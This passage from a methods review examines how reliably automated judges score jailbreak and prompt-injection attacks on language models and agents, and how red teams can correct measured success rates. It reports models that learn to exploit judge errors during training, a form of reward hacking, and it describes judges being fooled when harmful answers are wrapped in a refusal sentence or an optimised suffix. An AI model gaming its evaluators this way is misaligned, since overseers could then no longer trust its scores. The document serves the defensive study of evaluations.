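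Models have also learned to exploit judge errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge that tended to accept any answer with a confident opening. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:" and nothing useful. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The bank's loop discards empty replies before training, so it would catch those answers.

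Error rates measured before training can also go out of date. In one surveyed study, a checker with no answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a strong one. A judge's error rates may change in the same way when the attacker model improves, though Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested the backward or forward correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger, either. The forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes.

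So a red team can't assume that its judge has a single false positive rate. People need to check the attacks the judge marks as successful, separately for each style of attack and again as the attacker model changes.

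## How often judges are wrong about attacks

Two studies from 2026 compared judges' verdicts on attacks with people's, and they seem to disagree about the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to recognise attacks that achieve the goals in HarmBench. The classifier was right 90% of the time in one study and as little as 45% of the time in the other. Much of the gap may come from which attacks people labelled.

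### An audit of flagged responses

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) drew 100 HarmBench goals at random and attacked four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B) with five methods. Direct prompting sends the plain request repeatedly. GCG uses the target's gradients to find a string of text to append to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also learns from a judge's scores. PAIR has an attacker model revise a prompt. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

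StrongREJECT then scored every response, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the target was willing to comply, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

The paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, and the two batches it describes (2,370 and 4,272) add up to 6,642. It also says that 1,437 harmful responses make up 78% of the sample, but they are 22% of 6,642. The 78% cannot be right if, as the paper also says, each level from 1 to 5 has fewer responses than the one before, because the top three levels could then hold at most 60% of the sample.

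So people agreed with StrongREJECT on only about one flagged response in five, even by a lenient standard. That figure depends on how many responses the team labelled for each attack, so it isn't the precision for any single method. Precision also varies widely between pipelines. It was 91% for AgenticRed and 58% for Bayesian Red Teaming in the human checks mentioned earlier.

### Close to a coin flip

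Schwinn and colleagues next tested four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses, balanced so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and target, which means random guessing would be right half the time. They report the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another.

Accuracy varied with both the attack and the target. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses correctly and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. But each combination has only about 137 responses on average, so the standard error is about 4 points for each accuracy and about 6 for the difference. The paper also picked this contrast from a large grid. These results are strong evidence that the judges do badly on this sample, but much weaker evidence about which combinations are worst.

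A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The usual measure of ranking across thresholds is AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

The main weakness of the design is that people labelled only the responses StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so the study can't estimate how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed. The filter also removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the remaining cases were unusually hard. Schwinn and colleagues filtered the responses because labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget.

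The filter alone could account for much of the low accuracy. Suppose the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags 160 of 1,000 failed attacks, which is about its rate on its validation set, and StrongREJECT wrongly flags 100 of the same 1,000, including 80 of those 160. On the 100 responses that StrongREJECT flags, the classifier is wrong 80% of the time. If it still catches 97% of real successes, its accuracy on a balanced sample is about 59%, even though its error rates across all responses haven't changed. The study can't separate this effect from a real decline in the classifier's performance on optimised attacks.

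The hard cases still matter because they determine how many successes a red team counts. The judge in the hypothetical pipeline is right in 94% of all episodes but in only 40% of the episodes it flags.

### Better attacks or fooled judges

When an optimiser raises the judge's score, it may be finding more real successes or more of the judge's errors. Schwinn and colleagues looked for signs of the latter, called reward exploitation, by tracking several attacks as they ran. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat from early to late in the optimisation, and the responses didn't become easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the optimisers may be responding to noise in the judge's scores.

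The flat line doesn't establish this, because it too covers only flagged responses. If the flagged share rose from 1% to 10% while the harmful share of flagged responses stayed at 20%, the real success rate would rise from 0.2% to 2%, and the line would still be flat. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their filter probably explains why harm was already high at the start.

The comparison between GCG and GCG-REINFORCE is more informative, because they differ mainly in that GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's score to guide its search. JailJudge ranked GCG's responses somewhat better than chance, but GCG-REINFORCE's no better than chance, as expected if the judge's feedback had steered the search towards responses that judges misclassify. However, these figures are for one judge and one target.

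Best-of-N can exploit a judge's errors without learning anything, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. With the invented judge's 5% false positive rate, a goal on which every attack fails has a 5% chance of being judged a success after one attempt, 40% after ten and over 99% after 100. In one case, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

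That reversal is a good reason to distrust the original ranking, but the new one isn't reliable either. It comes from multiplying by precision, which is the chance that a single flagged response is a real success, while a goal counts as broken if any of its responses is. If a fifth of flagged responses are real, each goal has ten of them, and the errors are independent, then about 89% of the goals have at least one real success. Multiplying by precision would give 20%.

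The same reasoning is behind the paper's first remedy, which is to collect several judged successes per goal instead of stopping at the first. At the invented judge's 40% precision, the chance that at least one is real rises from 40% with one to 78% with three and 92% with five, if the judge's errors are independent. But judge errors often cluster by goal, as Xin found in mathematics, so five judged successes may all be false for the same reason. The remedy is therefore most useful when a person reads all five responses, because each is another chance to find a real success.

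### The same classifier on its validation set

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares HarmBench's classifier with three small chat models that were simply asked whether a response complied with the harmful request. Gao used the 596 responses on which HarmBench's developers had validated the classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct.

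His published figures imply that 270 responses were harmful and 326 were not, which is enough to calculate the false positive rates. The last column shows what each judge's precision would be in the invented pipeline, where 4% of attacks succeed.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 4% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 20% |
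| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 29% |

Recall is the share of real successes that the judge catches, or 1 − ρ1. The classifier rarely missed a success but flagged about one in six harmless responses. The chat models missed between a third and nearly all of the successes. The true attack success rate for these responses is 45%, but scoring them with Qwen2.5-3B would give 3%, and scoring them with the classifier would give 53%.

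The last column helps explain why a classifier can do well in validation but poorly in a red-teaming run. Nearly half the responses in the validation set were real successes, so false positives were a small part of what the classifier flagged. When only 4% of attacks succeed, its precision falls from 83.5% to 20%, even with the same error rates. The search can then make false positives more common, as the last section explained.

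Easy validation sets also hide judges' errors. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the human majority on 96 of 100 responses, but the human labellers agreed almost perfectly, so these were mostly clear cases. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested plain chat-model judges on a human-labelled set in which 21% of responses were successful attacks. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect judge, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 across models.

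Gao's chat models have roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, and he didn't tune their prompts, so a larger judge with a better prompt may well have higher recall. His results show that a team can't assume an untested chat model will work as a judge.

### Harmless words around a harmful answer

Gao then took responses that each judge had correctly flagged and, without changing the harmful content, added harmless text around it, such as a polite greeting, an educational framing or a refusal at the start. At least one of four such additions reversed 57% to 100% of the chat models' verdicts and 3.4% of the classifier's. Adding a single refusal sentence reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' verdicts.

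The two highest rates come from only 16 and 47 responses, because those judges had caught few successes. Two people checked a sample of 80 reversed verdicts. They disagreed on five, but after they settled those, all 80 responses still counted as harmful. In two of the five, the refusal sentence had misled one of the checkers as well.

Someone with access to the classifier's weights could fool it more easily. Gao used GCG to find text to append to the response, and this reversed the classifier's verdict in 21 of 30 cases. An attacker model in a black-box pipeline can't do this directly, because the target writes the text that the judge reads.

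These errors are false negatives, so they lower the reported success rate. They also affect training. If a target tends to refuse in its first sentence and then answer anyway, a judge with this weakness doesn't reward the attacker model for finding this behavior. In self-play, where the target also trains, the judge could reward the target for putting a refusal before a harmful answer.

### Choosing goals that are easier to judge

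Schwinn and colleagues also propose avoiding goals that are hard to judge. They ranked the 100 goals by how accurately the judges had scored them and kept the top 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. The judges' average accuracy on these goals was 70%.

Some of that improvement comes from using the same labels to choose goals and measure accuracy. With about 27 responses per goal in the balanced sample, some goals will look easy by luck. Even if all 100 goals were equally hard, keeping the 41 with the highest accuracy would raise the average by roughly 4 to 9 points, depending on how often the four judges make the same mistakes. The reported gain is 13 or 17 points, depending on which starting figure is right, so some of it is probably real.

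A benchmark like this could help compare attack methods. It is less useful to a red team that has to test particular goals, because subtle harms may be the first to be excluded. Even on the easier goals, the judges misjudged 30% of a balanced sample.

### Panels of judges

A common precaution is to use several judges. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for example, counts a response as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers do. If the judges' errors were independent, requiring two votes from three copies of the invented judge would cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.7% and raise precision from 40% to 84%.

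But judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.60. By the calculation used earlier for clustered errors, the three judges were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60) ≈ 1.4 independent ones. Individual judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A panel of eleven that mixed frontier and smaller open models was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges, but its majority vote was still right only 71% of the time.

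Choosing between two responses is a different task from deciding whether an attack worked, but the same pattern appears in another task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 99.99%.

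As a simple model of the invented pipeline, suppose that the three judges share a single verdict in 60% of episodes and err independently in the rest, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.6. Requiring two votes then raises precision only from 40% to 51%. A unanimous verdict of success is right 49% of the time, compared with over 99% if the judges always erred independently. If one judge mistakes a long, harmless answer for a successful attack, the other two probably will too, so their agreement adds little evidence.

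Schwinn and colleagues found signs that judges make the same mistakes when scoring attacks. On several goals, their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges were each 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges had misjudged. The three judges in *AutoRISE* also shared an error, as they all flagged harmless dark fiction.

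A team can still use disagreement between judges to decide which responses a person should read. But it should also sample from the unanimous verdicts, since the judges may all have made the same error.

### Recovering the true rate

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can apply the backward correction from the last section to a reported success rate. With q for the share of episodes that the judge counts as successes and p for the true share,

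p = (q − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the invented pipeline, it converts the judged 8% back to (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4%.

Both judge audits correct the measured success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which here gives 0.08 × 0.40 = 3.2%. This removes the false positives but leaves out the successes that the judge missed. Dividing by the recall of 80% adds them back, which brings the rate to 4%.

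Correcting a success rate with a precision measured on a different set can give a badly wrong result. If the invented pipeline used the HarmBench classifier, it would report a success rate of about 19%. Multiplying that by the classifier's validation precision of 83.5% gives 16%, four times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that corrections of this kind fail when the share of real successes differs between the labelled data and the new data. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

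### When the correction breaks

At low success rates, small changes in the false positive rate matter. Suppose the invented judge's rate rises from 5% to 7% during training, but the formula still assumes 5%. The judged success rate becomes 9.9%, and the formula gives 6.6%, although the true rate is still 4%. If the false positive rate falls to 3% instead, the formula gives 1.4%. A tuner could easily mistake either change for a real difference between configurations.

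Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble of language-model judges to score eight open-weight models under eleven attacks. On 859 responses labeled by humans, the ensemble flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 18.65% of responses to attacks. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a true rate of harmful responses of −42%.

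Even if every response had been harmless, a judge with a false positive rate of 37.9% would have flagged about twice as many as it did. So its false positive rate must have been much lower on the benchmark than on the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise but consider the ensemble stable enough to compare models. Such comparisons are valid only if the ensemble's error rates are similar across models, which they acknowledge may not be true.

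Comparisons are the most vulnerable to judge errors. As the example of two attack styles showed, correcting both scores with the same error rates can't reverse a wrong ranking, and it enlarges the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

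Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In his mathematics example, the judges' indices for the two models weren't clearly different, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between models that were almost equally accurate.

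### Spending human labels

The error rates themselves are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · ρ0(1 − ρ0)/m₀ + p² · ρ1(1 − ρ1)/m₁ ] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)²

where n is the number of judged episodes, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes that people have labelled. When successes are rare, the m₀ term dominates, so most of the labels should go to failures.

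Suppose the team behind the invented pipeline has 10,000 judged episodes and can pay people to label 400 of them. The table compares three ways to use those labels, assuming that every episode has its own goal.

| What people label | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|
| 340 real failures and 60 real successes, for the formula | 1.6 points |
| 400 random episodes, ignoring the judge | 1.0 point |
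| 200 judged successes and 200 judged failures, drawn at random | 0.7 points |

The formula does worst, and the table makes it look better than it is, because nobody knows which episodes are the 60 real successes until people have labelled them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the formula to do better than using the same number of human labels directly.

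The third method uses the judge only to sort the episodes. People estimate the share of real successes in each pile, and the team weights the two shares by the size of the piles:

p = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.0087 ≈ 4%

This doesn't require stable error rates, because the labels come from the same episodes whose success rate the team wants to estimate. Fiedler's results also support using labels from the model under evaluation. In his biology example, a method that used them correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

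*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) audited its two judges on equal samples of judged successes and judged failures. People agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of the other's, and every disagreement was a false positive. The paper warns that this doesn't prove the judges never miss a success. In the invented pipeline, a sample of 200 judged failures would contain about two real successes on average, and about one such sample in six would contain none. A team that found none would estimate the success rate at 3.2%, even though the judge misses one success in five.

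## Cheaper ways to score an attack

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but few teams can afford one for every episode. Even a language-model judge can take more than half of a pipeline's budget, as the three judges did in *AutoRISE*. A team can spend less by checking for success with a program, training a small judge to imitate a large one, calling the large judge for only some episodes, or attacking a cheaper target, but each of these methods adds its own errors.

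### Checks that need no judge

Some attacks succeed only if something happens outside the conversation. If the goal is to make a banking agent transfer money, a program can check the account records for the transfer. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo, the agent test mentioned earlier, has check functions that inspect the simulated inboxes and accounts after each run to see, for example, whether the agent sent an email. Such a check costs almost nothing, and a long, confident answer doesn't affect its result.

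This works when the harm is an action or a known piece of data, because the team can specify in advance what a successful attack looks like. The team can't use it for harm that depends on what a text means, such as dangerous advice.

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) describes an attacker model called Slingshot that was trained on this kind of check. Slingshot has no tools of its own, so it must persuade an agent to misuse the agent's tools. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the required tool calls with the right arguments, or if a sensitive string leaks. A language-model judge adds partial credit for coherent attacks, and without that credit the success rate on difficult new tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. The judge's ratings can't inflate the reported success rate, but they can still skew training because, before penalties, a failed attack with a perfect coherence rating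 gets the same reward as a successful attack with a rating of zero.

A check that misses many successes can still need fewer episodes than a judge. In the invented pipeline, distinguishing a 4% success rate from an 8% one would take about 1,140 episodes per configuration with a check that misses half of the real successes but never counts a failure as a success, compared with about 1,500 with the judge. This holds only if the check misses the same share of successes under both configurations.

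Strict checks count an attack as failed if the agent tries to send money to the attacker but gets the account number wrong, even though that agent is unsafe. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses AgentDojo's strict rule, which requires the right arguments, and adds a relaxed count that includes harmful tool calls with wrong or incomplete ones. In some trials the strict success rate was zero, but the agents had often put off a payment because the details were incomplete, which doesn't show that they resisted the attack. To help distinguish inability from resistance, AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as an ordinary user request and checks whether it can do the task.

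Loose checks have the opposite problem. Agent Security Bench, another public test, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, the success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. Some of the attacker's tools were also harmless. The check had recorded every tool call correctly, but most of those calls were weak evidence that the attack had worked.

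Programs that search text for patterns are easier to exploit than programs that check what an agent did. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker directly on detectors from garak. The malware detector only looked for code in the reply, and the attacker learned to make vague requests for a security script, which often produced harmless code that the detector could still reward. The detector also missed real code, especially in Python, and had no patterns for PowerShell, so a harmful script could receive no reward.

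Sometimes the scorer has to check that the attack is valid. One of the bank's targets is a detector of personal information, and the attacker model has to hide a given value, such as a phone number, in a text. If the attacker leaves the number out, the detector finds nothing and the attack looks like a success. Liu and colleagues therefore give credit only if the text contains the value. But an exact text match can reject a value written with unusual characters or separators that a reader would recognise. On 800 attacker-generated cases, a program that transcribed an image of the text and then searched for the value missed 19% of the values that were present and accepted 5% of the cases without one. Opus 4.8, a large language model, missed 3.5% and wrongly accepted 3.0%.

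### Small judges that imitate large ones

If a team can't define success in code, it can train a small model on the verdicts of a large judge model, which is called distillation. Those verdicts are often already in the logs, so the labels cost nothing extra.

Liu and colleagues did this at the bank, with Opus 4.8 as the large judge and Laya, a model with 421 million weights, as the small one. They replaced Laya's output layer with one that outputs only "break" or "no break", then trained Laya on 48,538 logged turns. On 6,038 turns with attacks that weren't in the training data, its agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% before training to 92.3% after.

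The published precision and recall imply that Opus had marked about 21% of the test turns as breaks, so a judge that always answered "no break" would have agreed with it about 79% of the time. After training, Laya flagged about 5.5% of the turns Opus had cleared and missed 16% of the breaks Opus had flagged. The test turns came from the same training runs as the rest of the data, so the result doesn't show how Laya would do on a new run with a different attacker.

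Laya's errors come on top of the large judge's. Suppose the invented pipeline switches to a small judge that disagrees with the old one's verdicts at those rates, whether or not the attack really worked. The false positive rate rises from 5% to 9.4% and the false negative rate from 20% to 32%. Telling 4% from 8% then takes about 3,200 episodes per configuration, up from 1,500. So even if the small judge were free, it would save money here only if judging made up more than about 53% of the cost of an episode.

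Laya would certainly be faster. Its median time per verdict was 27 milliseconds, while Opus took 3.6 seconds. But Laya was judging whether a reply broke a policy, and Opus was checking whether a value was present in an attack, so the ratio of 130 to 1 isn't a measured speed-up.

A small judge can also learn the large judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues looked for breaks where Opus's explanation suggested that the target had done something wrong, but not what the attack was meant to cause. They found 274, and one of the researchers read them all and confirmed that they were false wins. The team then gave the cases to Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev rejected 223 (81%).

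A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100% on this test, so the 81% has to be compared with ordinary turns, where Jev rejected only 34% of the breaks that Opus had credited. The gap suggests that Jev can tell many of the false wins from real ones. Liu and colleagues didn't report how the trained Laya did on the 274 cases. Since it learned from Opus's labels, it may well have learned to credit false wins too. The 274 cases also don't show how common false wins are, because the team searched for them specifically.

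Liu and colleagues never used a replacement judge during training, which is the most important test. All these comparisons use recorded conversations, where the attacker model can't react to the new judge. The experiments with the trigger words "Certainly" and "python" showed that an error that is rare at first can become dominant once a model earns reward for it. A judge that agrees with Opus on 92% of old attacks could therefore still be a poor reward signal for producing new ones.

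### Escalating the uncertain cases

A cascade combines both judges. The cheap judge scores every episode, and the expensive one scores only those where the cheap one is unsure.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on choosing the better of two answers. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts and GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the cascade passed the pair to GPT-6 if Jev's confidence fell below a threshold fixed in advance. The cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The cost fell by less than the number of GPT-6 calls, presumably because GPT-6 reasons for longer on hard pairs.

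The savings depend on the task. On two new sets of questions, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade matched GPT-6 but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. The threshold also has to be chosen using labelled examples from the same task. Li and colleagues found that choosing the threshold with the best observed accuracy on about 100 labels carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points. A more cautious rule, which uses the lower end of a confidence interval, cut that risk to about 5%.

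Confidence predicted Jev's errors less well when the worse answer was more elaborately written. This is a concern for red teams because long, detailed, harmless answers mislead many attack judges. If the cheap judge is confidently wrong about such an answer, the cascade never passes it to the next judge.

The expensive judge may not help even when it does see them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three cheaper language-model judges on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. In some of these cases, the human raters may have followed conventions that no judge knew about. But even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with Jev beat the best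 single judge by at most 2.7 points. So a cascade of models mainly saves money, and a team still needs people to find the errors that the models share.

### Checking a random sample

Those people should see some confident verdicts as well as uncertain ones. But if they check uncertain episodes more often, the checked episodes are no longer a fair sample. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this, much as the team earlier weighted judged successes and judged failures by the size of each pile. Let h_i be the probability that episode i gets a check, and s_i its true outcome. The estimated success rate over n episodes is

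p̂ = (1/n) · Σ s_i / h_i

where the sum covers only the checked episodes. Each episode adds s_i/h_i with probability h_i and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds s_i. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that every episode has some chance of a check and the checker is right.

Suppose the team runs 1,000 episodes, 40 of them real successes. The cheap judge is unsure about 100 episodes, which include 30 of the successes, and people check them all. The other 900 contain the remaining 10 successes. People check a random 90 of these and find one. The plain average over the 190 checked episodes is 31/190, or 16%, because uncertain episodes are overrepresented. With weights, the 30 successes count once each and the other one counts ten times:

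(30 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 1,000 = 4%

Checking only the uncertain episodes would have given an estimate of 3%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points for these 1,000 episodes, compared with 1.3 points for 190 checks chosen at random. This advantage disappears if the cheap judge's confidence is a poor guide. If only 20 of the 40 successes were among the uncertain episodes, both methods would have a standard error of 1.3 points.

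The same weighting can correct the reward in training. Unchecked episodes keep the judge's score J, and checked ones get

r = J + (s − J) / h

This reward equals s when averaged over whether the episode gets a check. A policy gradient that uses it therefore targets the true success rate, even when the judge's errors depend on the style of attack. In the two-style example, style B would no longer win by producing more false positives.

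The correction makes the reward noisier. With h = 10%, a false positive earns 1 when nobody checks it and −9 when somebody does, so its average reward is zero but the variance is 9. Since the hypothetical judge is wrong in 5.6% of episodes, the correction adds about 0.50 to the variance of the reward, 13 times the variance of the true outcome. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also reintroduce some bias, because the standard deviation depends on which episodes the team checked.

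When successes are rare, it is better to check every judged success, which is only 8% of episodes in the invented pipeline. This removes all the false positives, so telling a 4% success rate from an 8% one takes about 700 episodes per configuration instead of 1,500. That saves $400 in episodes and requires about 66 checks, so it saves money overall if a check costs less than about $6. Checking a small random sample of judged failures would also show whether the judge has begun to miss a new kind of success.

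### Choosing which labels to buy

Some wrong scores harm training more than others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of true labels while a model learns mathematics. The model writes several answers to each question, and the most common answer serves as a provisional label. The trainer can obtain the true answer for a few questions.

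They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update:

gap = ‖A − Ã‖

Here A lists the group's standardised advantages under the true label, and Ã lists them under the provisional one. If all twelve attacks in a group fail but the judge marks one as a success, the gap is √12, or about 3.5, because the true advantages are all zero. If the judge makes no mistakes, the gap is zero and a true label would add nothing.

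The gap can't be computed before buying the label, so the method, CARE, predicts it. A small classifier estimates whether the provisional label is right, using signals such as the answers' agreement and length. CARE keeps the questions whose provisional labels are rated most reliable, giving less weight to those with less certain labels. For the rest, a second classifier predicts the gap. CARE buys labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps and drops the others from training. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

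| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest actual gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because many of the others still had wrong provisional labels. CARE beat the method that was given the actual gaps but kept every question in training, so much of CARE's advantage must come from dropping or down-weighting doubtful scores. A red team could do the same at little cost by leaving out groups where the judge's scores are uncertain, although it would then learn less about attacks that are hard to judge.

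Mathematics also needs fewer labels, because one correct answer is enough to grade every attempt at a question, while twelve attacks on one goal need twelve separate verdicts. CARE selects labels for their effect on training, so the team can't average them to estimate a success rate. That estimate requires a random or properly weighted sample.

### Cheaper targets

Running the target may be the largest cost, as it was in *AMT-X*. A team can then develop attacks on a cheaper stand-in, such as a small open model, and test only some of them on the real target. The difference between an attack's success rates on the two models is the transfer error, and running more episodes on the stand-in doesn't reduce it.

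Nellessen and Kachman measured this by training Slingshot against one model and testing it on others, with 100 attempts at each of 41 tasks. The middle column shows how the same attacker model did without training, using whichever of two prompts gave the better result.

| Target | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B (used in training) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
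| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The attacks worked about as well on DeepSeek as on Gemini, but an untrained attacker already succeeded on 41% of attempts against Gemini, so training added only 15 points there. Nellessen and Kachman had chosen tasks where the untrained attacker nearly always failed against the training target, and many of these were evidently easier on other models. A related model wasn't a safe stand-in either, since most attacks failed against the larger Qwen. Training made the attacker worse against GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 3. A team that tuned on Qwen 2.5 32B and never tested the real target could be wrong by 9 to 67 points.

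Rescoring on the real target is therefore essential. Suppose the invented pipeline's attacks succeed in 10% of episodes on a stand-in and 4% on the real target, and that every attack that works on the real target also works on the stand-in. If the team runs a random sample on both targets, the sample's real-target results alone give a more precise estimate of the real rate than subtracting the average difference from the stand-in's rate. The real outcome has a variance of 0.0384, while the difference has a variance of 0.06 − 0.06² = 0.0564.

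The stand-in is more useful for deciding what to try. In this example, 40% of the attacks that work on the stand-in also work on the real target, so 100 real episodes using them would produce 40 successes on average, compared with 4 for attacks chosen at random. In practice, some attacks will fail on the stand-in but work on the real target, and a team that rescores only the stand-in's successes will never find them. The team should also test a random sample of the failures on the real target.

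A simulator can keep the real target and replace its surroundings, as OpenAI's simulator does for the Atlas attacker. Errors then come from the simulated surroundings. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the tools in Agent Security Bench return the same replies whatever the agent enters. In AgentDojo, some planted instructions overwrote information that the agent needed for the user's task, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. The agent also failed one check for sending two messages when the task called for one. After the team fixed such problems, GPT-4o completed 72.2% of user tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

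### When to update a learned scorer

A small judge learns from the attacks of one period, but the attacker model keeps changing after that. No published experiment has shown how often to retrain the judge, so a fixed schedule would be a guess. CARE updates its classifiers every round with new labels and keeps the older labels in the training data. That suits a classifier that trains in seconds, but a red team may not get enough new labels each round to do the same.

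The alternative is to watch for signs that the scorer is getting worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments without true labels, the accuracy of the provisional labels fell steadily before the model's performance collapsed, so regular checks would have given a warning. The share of episodes that a cascade escalates should also rise when attacks become unfamiliar, which provides a signal at no extra cost. But this signal won't reveal an attack that the cheap judge confidently misjudges.

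For those attacks, people have to check judged successes. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall in precision from 40% to 20% requires about 80 checked successes before the fall and 80 after it. The invented pipeline judges 8% of episodes successful, so it needs 1,000 episodes to produce 80 judged successes. A 2,400-episode run like the bank's would yield about 190, enough for only one such comparison. In a short run, the team therefore can't rely on this test to decide when to retrain. It should check every judged success as it arrives and retrain as soon as the same kind of false win appears several times.

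After the judge is updated, its old and new scores are no longer comparable. A bandit or a Gaussian process that mixes them may rate a configuration higher only because the more lenient version of the judge scored it. The team should keep every target response and rescore them all with the new judge, which takes no new calls to the attacker model or the target. With a policy gradient method that discards each batch after one gradient step, the team only needs to change judges between batches, so that the same version scores every attack in a group.

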